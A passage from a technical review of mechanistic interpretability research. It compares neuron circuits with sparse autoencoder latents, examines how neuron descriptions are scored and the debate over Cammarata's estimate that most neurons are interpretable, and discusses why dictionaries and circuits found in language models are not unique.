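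The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and four types of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. For instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference. They then kept the top neurons, set the others to their means, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

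When neurons were ranked with integrated gradients, a common method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The researchers then used RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect from a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is roughly as many components as the SAE circuits needed. The comparison gave the SAEs an advantage, because their circuits could include the SAE's error term.

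Two hundred neurons are a small fraction of the model's roughly 459,000, but the score covers only what the neurons add. The researchers ablated only neurons and left the attention layers working. The sentences followed simple templates, and the scores are averages, which can hide errors on individual prompts. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

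Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Claude. Strengthening or weakening the neurons changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

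Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons, which makes this agreement less surprising. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all latent activations. However, with 10–100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from Google's public transcoders, though not lower than those built from TopK transcoders. A graph that includes every neuron automatically has a replacement score of 1, but it is too large to read.

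Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups the neurons in a circuit and has a language model describe each group. A low neuron count does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued separately in October 2026. Faithfulness measures the effect of keeping the neurons, so a circuit can score 100% even if every description of its parts is wrong.

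## How much of a component its written description captures

People can understand a circuit only if each of its latents or neurons has a description, such as "names of US states". Here f is how strongly the component activates on a token, and g is the activation a reader would predict from the description alone.

A language model usually writes the description. Researchers score it by giving it to a second model, the judge, which is not shown the component's actual activations. Two tests are common. In detection, the judge reads new passages and predicts which ones activate the component, and the score is usually the share of correct predictions. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the component activates on each token, and researchers compare these predictions with the actual activations.

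### Detection and simulation scores

The same description can get very different scores on these tests. Suppose that a neuron responds to "Colorado" and half as strongly to "Denver", and that researchers try two descriptions of it on four tokens:

| Token | Real strength | Predicted from "names of US states" | Predicted from "Colorado and places in it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 8 | 8 | 8 |
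| Denver | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Utah | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with real strength | | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Explained share | | −82% | 64% |

"Names of US states" has a negative explained share, but both descriptions would do almost perfectly at detection if researchers mixed passages about Colorado with random ones, because random text seldom mentions any state. If the other passages were about Utah, "names of US states" would fail because it fits them too.

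In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the user leogao suggests judging SAEs partly by whether people can write explanations that are necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active. For example, "names of US states" is neither for a neuron that also responds to Denver and ignores Utah. Detection against random text mostly checks whether a description fits the passages that activate the component, and only weakly checks whether it is too broad.

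Many simulation scores are correlations, including those of the OpenAI project that popularized automated descriptions in 2023. A correlation of 0.6 means that the predictions explain at most 36% of the variance, not 60%, even after the best possible rescaling.

A judge with high detection accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate a component and 95% of those that do not. If only 1 in 100 passages of ordinary text activates the component, then out of 10,000 passages the judge correctly picks 95 and wrongly picks 495, so only about 16% of its picks are right.

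### From descriptions back to activations

With an SAE, the descriptions' errors come on top of the reconstruction error. Let x be the activation and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction. Let d be the reconstruction we get by replacing every latent's strength with the strength predicted from its description. Then

x − d = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − d)

Suppose x̂ explains 90% of the variance of x, and d explains 60% of the variance of x̂. If the SAE's residual is uncorrelated with both x̂ and d, the variance of x̂ is 90% of the variance of x. The descriptions leave 40% of that unexplained, or 36% of the variance of x, and the SAE leaves another 10% unexplained. The descriptions therefore explain the remaining 54% of the variance of x, which is 0.9 × 0.6.

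The product is only a rough guide if the two errors are correlated. With the same variances, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the explained share from 54% to 46%, and a correlation of −0.2 raises it to 62%. Engels and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, so if the predicted strengths are also too low, the errors are positively correlated. The correlation can also be negative, because a description can make up for an SAE's mistakes. For example, if a latent switches on only above some threshold, predicting a weak response below the threshold moves d away from x̂ but closer to x.

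The 60% must also be a share of the whole reconstruction's variance, which can differ from the average score of the descriptions. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, and their descriptions explain 30% and 90% of these variances. The average score is 60%, but together the descriptions explain only 36% of the reconstruction's variance (2.7 + 0.9 out of 10), and so 32% of the activation's. Detection accuracy cannot be used in the product because it is not a share of variance.

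### Inputs, outputs and shared words

Detection and simulation check when a component is active, but not what it does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John. Someone who looks only at the inputs would think that the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, when it appears to have one simple effect on the output.

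A shared word can cause similar confusion on the input side. If a neuron activates for both the lender and the riverside meanings of "bank", standard measures count this as superposition, two unrelated concepts packed into one neuron. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that the neuron may simply respond to the word. They separate the two explanations with a two-by-two design that varies word and meaning independently, and attribute some of the apparent superposition to the shared word. The number of concepts researchers find in a neuron therefore depends partly on whether they count words or meanings.

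Descriptions also depend on the text researchers collect them from. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

### Cammarata's estimate of 90%

These difficulties caused much of a public dispute about neurons in autumn 2026. For years, most researchers had thought neurons were too muddled to describe. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0. The OpenAI project of the same year, which Nick Cammarata started, rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

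In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls these results and argues that the outlook is now far better. The most famous muddled neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were.

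The estimate for language models comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A neuron in a modern MLP adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation can be positive or negative, so each neuron has two poles with opposite effects. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles mainly do one job, though many also have minor uses related to it. Another 7% do two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

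Cammarata's claim is weaker than "90% of neurons have one meaning." If 10% of poles lack a single main function, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two of them occur in the same neuron. Even a neuron with two clear poles may have two unrelated functions, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth to related patterns "recursive generalization" and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary mixing. That seems reasonable if we want to know whether a network is too tangled to understand, but a description that mentions only "iy" would miss some of what the neuron does.

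The number is an experienced researcher's estimate rather than a measurement, and Cammarata is open about how rough it is. The essay includes it mainly because early readers felt lost without a percentage. It varies with the layer and with how many weak activations the auditor counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can add errors. One tool wrongly listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Among neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered, but these samples were small.

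### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

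Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, selected anew for each token, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, and they call the effect on the model's capabilities modest. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, however, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing between 18% and 73% of the pretraining compute. The relationship between loss and compute would differ in a large model, so this comparison is only a reason not to read 2.9% as "97% explained".

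Next, they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were truly polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated roles, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare "Tornado" mode.

Finally, language-model agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

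- Given a description, a judge could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and put back strengths simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the restorable damage, for strong activations.
- From descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

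The written texts are good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, because a vague description would be little help in writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. They do not show that the descriptions are complete, since a model could write an excellent passage about Colorado from a description that omits other things the neuron responds to.

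The 95% has the same weakness as any detection score against random text. The 73% is closer to what we want to know, because it measures an effect on the model and requires the right strengths. However, its denominator is an upper limit on the damage that can be restored, rather than the total damage. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 can be restored. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 restores 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

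The test replaces one neuron while the rest of the network works normally, so its result also doesn't imply that descriptions of all the neurons together would preserve 73% of the model. Errors could build up, as they do with transcoders, if researchers simulated every neuron at once.

Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are also easier to describe precisely. This gives some support to Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations, although the two studies used different models.

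### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by pseudonymous researchers (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the same limit Goodfire used.

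In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed went up:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
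| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons shows whether networks become relatively sparser with size, but the readability of an explanation depends on the number of neurons, and 286,000 for one token are far too many to read. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons, partly because their circuits had to preserve only the difference between two verb forms, not the whole prediction. Some of the increase in the number of neurons with model size may also come from the test, because larger models have lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller margin for error.

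inneratom-ai also reexamined the result for Goodfire's own model. The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept excludes the shared expert, which they left intact. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the same rule kept about 18% of the neurons active on a token. When they ranked all of these neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. All three figures are correct, and the 7.8% and 18% figures differ only in which neurons are counted.

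Expert neurons seem unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only if we look at the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by k-means clustering instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

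If descriptions work best for strong activations, the dense models are harder to describe. Only 6% of a neuron's activations fall above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, while Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token. Descriptions that covered only that 6% would miss at least 72% of the activations the model needs, though these would be the weaker ones.

None of this refutes Cammarata's 90% figure. A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons at once even if each has one clear job, and a neuron that is rarely active may have several jobs. The title of inneratom-ai's post is about cleanness in the sense of sparsity, and the group plans a separate labeling study to test the figure.

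### What neurons contribute to the output

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their main result is that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron counts as a mixture here only if it contributes several things at once. The neuron that promotes "John" responds to unrelated subjects but contributes only one thing, so it does not count. A researcher who sorted the passages that activate it by subject could count it as a mixture. The rate could therefore be 1% when judged by output and much higher when judged by input. The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons.

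They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a good description of one neuron usually doesn't explain how the model recalls a fact, but the other neurons involved can generally be interpreted too.

Readable neurons can be useful even when their explanations are incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

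In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because compression is needed more in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into simple pieces, they found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If this view is right, neurons may be the natural parts to describe inside an MLP, but the activations passed between layers would still need a learned dictionary, such as an SAE.

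### The skeptics and the 0.01%

The news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting includes skeptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Jacob Hilton, who works at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

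Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts does not doubt interpretability in general. In an earlier essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues against the view that neural networks can never be understood, pointing out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

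The percentages in this dispute have different denominators:

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| About 90% have one main job (Cammarata) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, in preliminary audits |
| 92.2% removed (Tigges and colleagues) | Neurons in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on each token |
| 2.9% increase (Tigges and colleagues) | The intact model's loss |
| 95% accuracy (Tigges and colleagues) | A judge's decisions about passages, compared with random text |
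| 73% recovered (Tigges and colleagues) | The restorable damage from removing one neuron, for strong activations |
| 21.5% needed (inneratom-ai) | All MLP neurons in Gemma 3 27B, on each token |
| About 1% or less (Shone and Dunlap) | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributes to the output |
| Under 0.01% understood (Hilton) | The "inner workings" of top models, with no stated unit |

These figures can all be true. The 1.7% from 2023 does not contradict the 90%, because it comes from an older model and a stricter test, in which a description had to predict the neuron's activations. Cammarata's 90% counts parts that a person can label, while Hilton's 0.01% seems to be about how much of the whole computation people can follow. Hilton's figure is a judgment with no repeatable measurement behind it.

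Even if most descriptions are right, an explanation that depends on many of them can fail. Suppose that following a behavior from the prompt to the answer requires 88 descriptions to be right, and that each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 88 are right is below 0.01%. Real behaviors may involve many more parts. If 90% of the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs on a token had one main function, almost 29,000 would not.

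Cammarata and Potts disagree about how much labeled parts help. Cammarata sees them as a reason for optimism, because researchers can study the network directly instead of first training an approximation of it. Potts thinks the hard problems remain. The parity function shows why this objection is serious, because each of its inputs can have a clear meaning even though no single input explains any of the variance in the output. The more a network relies on combinations of parts, the less a list of accurate descriptions of those parts explains its behavior. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

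## Different decompositions that explain equally well

Even an accurate list of a model's parts may be only one of several lists that explain its activations equally well. Suppose that a model's activations represent objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular. Each activation is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, so only four activations are possible. One dictionary has latents for red, blue, square and circle, and describes each object with two of them. Another has latents for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, and describes each object with one. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and have a length of 1, the dictionaries compare as follows:

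| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 4 | 4 |
| Active latents per object (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Explained share | 100% | 100% |

The combined latents have the lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths. An SAE trained with either penalty would therefore tend to learn "red square" instead of "red" and "square". This would happen even if the model's later layers used color and shape separately, because the SAE's training loss does not depend on those layers.

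The separate latents are not unique either. We can add any vector to both color directions and subtract it from both shape directions without changing any sum of a color and a shape direction, much as we can shift effects between the terms of an additive model.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use an example with three colors and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A dictionary with a separate latent for each color and each shape needs six latents, and one with a latent for each color-shape combination needs nine, so an SAE may switch from separate to combined latents when its dictionary grows.

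### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

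Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia with different random seeds, and only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. After they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents had worse automated descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

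The amount of sharing fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs, which are penalized for the sum of their activation strengths, were more stable than TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents:

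| SAE | L0 | Explained share | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 3.8% |

TopK and JumpReLU explain the same share, but TopK has three times as many unstable latents. More training does not eliminate the instability completely. In the main TopK setup, the fraction of unstable latents leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

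The unstable latents contributed much less than the stable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing four times as many of them did less damage to both. They were also active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which automated descriptions often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable features fell sharply.

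SAEs trained with different seeds may describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true directions were spread throughout the space, and SAEs with different seeds recovered them almost every time. Another twenty lay in a single plane, and the SAEs' latents for these reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any two non-parallel directions span a plane, so an SAE can represent it in many ways.

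In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the subspace calculated from one SAE fitted the other SAEs' unstable latents well. This supports the same explanation but does not prove it for every latent. The subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's, so even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance on average.

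### Latents that split as dictionaries grow

Changing the size of the dictionary can change its concepts as well as its directions. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three latents in a larger SAE. These were for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

SAE stitching tests whether larger SAEs only divide existing concepts more finely by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries new information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 was used to separate the two groups in GPT-2.

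In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 did not resemble any latent in an SAE with 768 latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". So the smaller SAE was incomplete as well as less detailed. Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "red square" would resemble latents for "red" and "square".

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction with an average of four of its 2,304 latents. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

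These results are good evidence that many latents are combinations, but the parts do not fully account for them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the unexplained 45%. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents.

### Many circuits for one behavior

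*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every circuit in them. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 only if they differ. Each of 85 circuits in this network computed XOR perfectly on its own.

The researchers then looked for ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit. Some of this ambiguity comes from turning continuous activations into zeros and ones. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", but AND if weıraise that threshold to 1.5.

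They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could implement it. They tested each match with interchange interventions, copying the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings from an algorithm to the network that passed every test.

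Increasing each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when networks had to learn several logic gates at once, but adding gates beyond four didn't noticeably reduce it further. A language model has far more parts than these networks, which allows more explanations, but it also has to do far more, which may rule some out.

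Language models can have different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in the IOI task when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always preferred the right name to the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits but about twice the overlap expected between random sets of the same sizes.

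Fewer alternative circuits qualify when they must do more than prefer one name to another. With a different search method, the two least similar circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) overlapped by 6% when training rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution.

The circuits from 20 searches with the penalty also had 11 connections in common, which were enough by themselves for an accuracy above 90%. Removing three of these connections from the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to 31%. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are not essential, because removing any one of them made almost no difference, and because separate circuits for each order of the names could work without any of the three. Still, the circuits seem to share more of their mechanism than an overlap of 4% suggests.

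*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation on another task. The researchers had five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found for only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between groups.

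To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected different mechanisms. The tests could still miss small differences or specialization inside a component. Different lists of connections are therefore not enough to show that a model has different mechanisms.

### Conditions for a unique dictionary

None of this rules out a correct dictionary that current methods only partly find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a unique efficient dictionary exists under three conditions:

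- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M "atomic" features, with no negative strengths.
- Any 2K of these directions are far enough from being redundant that two different sparse sums never give the same activation.
- Every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary enough to fill all the available dimensions.

Under these conditions, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K latents at a time, and one with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K. A dictionary that matches both M and K must be the atomic one, apart from the order of its latents. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more latents at a time.

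The colored shapes don't meet the third condition, because red and blue never occur together and the strengths never vary. If the strengths of color and shape varied independently, the red squares would spread out over part of a plane. A single "red square" latent could reproduce only the points along one line in that plane, so the combined dictionary would no longer be exact. A decomposition that is exact on simple data can therefore fail on more varied data.

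A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to include every feature and only approximate the activations. It assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature in the data almost always appears with another. Under these conditions, an SAE with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency is at least some constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common.

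This guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the number of latents, m. For 131,072 latents, that number is about 362 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the features.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and again used a similarity of 0.7 to identify matches.

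1. Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
3. Broad features that split should return in large enough dictionaries. A latent for the prefix "a" detected 96% of the examples with the prefix "ab" in the smallest SAE, but its counterpart detected only 24% with 2,048 latents. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back up to 95%.

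According to the theory, splitting comes from having too few latents. An SAE with only two latents might learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent responds to all pets, while an SAE with three can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". Allowing too few latents to be active at once has the same effect. The dip for "a" disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest.

These results are a good reason to doubt that larger dictionaries only produce finer fragments. They are compatible with the seed experiments, since both suggest that common features are the most reproducible. But the theory's first condition rules out the dense part that language models' activations seem to have. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

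### A more consistent training method

Part of the seed problem may come from the encoder. An ordinary SAE calculates all its latents' strengths in one step, and errors in that step affect how the dictionary learns. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a search for the best strengths for each activation. To correct for shrinkage, their method, ConSDL, then recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the sparsity penalty before updating the dictionary. Another penalty discourages near-duplicate latents from being active together.

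ConSDL recovered almost all the true directions in 16 artificial datasets that differed in the number of features and how much the features varied in frequency. Ordinary SAEs did well on only some of these datasets. When all features were equally common, the average similarity between TopK's latents and the true directions fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of directions rose from 3,072 to 12,288.

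On real activations from two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 across seeds. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The latents' strengths improved more clearly, with a correlation of 0.78 across seeds, 13.3% higher than the best alternative. Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters, and the search takes more computation than an encoder.

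A dictionary can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. A method that always returned "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" would be perfectly consistent even if the model used color and shape separately. In the artificial data, methods with more consistent dictionaries also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90), but those data were built as sparse sums of directions.

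Even with a consistent method, the researcher still has to choose the size of the dictionary. In a vision model, one ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six latents, including ones for fur, tails and puppies, in a dictionary four times as large.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Two dictionaries can describe the same subspace with different directions, as the SAEs with different seeds seem to do in part. Any change to an activation within that subspace can be described in either dictionary, so the result of making the change is compatible with both descriptions. Researchers may find that the model responds mainly to one direction. That would make a dictionary containing that direction more convenient, but it would not make the other dictionary false.

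Dictionaries can also describe the same concepts at different levels of detail. A latent for golden retrievers is useful for finding pictures of the breed, while separate latents for fur and tails are useful for finding out which visual details the model recognizes. Méloux and colleagues relate this to explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that several explanations can be valid because they serve different purposes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines an interpretation of a circuit relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Under this definition, a circuit has more than one interpretation, and the most detailed is the circuit itself.

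We cannot accept several explanations at once when they make conflicting causal predictions. Suppose we change the activation of the neuron that adds its two inputs from 1 to 2. If the rest of the network treats the neuron as OR, the output should stay the same, because both values mean "true". If it treats the neuron as AND, the value changes from "false" to "true", and the output may change as well. Researchers can change the activation and see which prediction is right.

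An intervention can distinguish between explanations only if they predict different results. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found all passed the same interchange interventions, so choosing among them would require a different kind of test. In the colored shapes example, the later layers might use color and shape separately, or they might recognize each of the four objects as a unit. Swapping colors or shapes between real objects cannot distinguish between these explanations either, because every swap produces one of the same four activations.

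A researcher could instead give the later layers the red direction without any shape. If those layers still identify the color, they can use the red direction separately. But this activation never occurs for real objects, so the result would be weaker evidence about how the model normally processes a red square.

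## Rare inputs and worst cases

The explained share weights each input by how often it occurs, so an approximation can miss a rare behavior completely and lose almost nothing. Suppose that a model's output has a variance of 1 on ordinary inputs, and that on one input in 10,000 it jumps by 10. An approximation matches the model perfectly everywhere else but misses every jump:

variance of the output = 1 + 10² ÷ 10,000 = 1.01

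mean squared residual = 10² ÷ 10,000 = 0.01

explained share = 1 − 0.01 ÷ 1.01 = 99%

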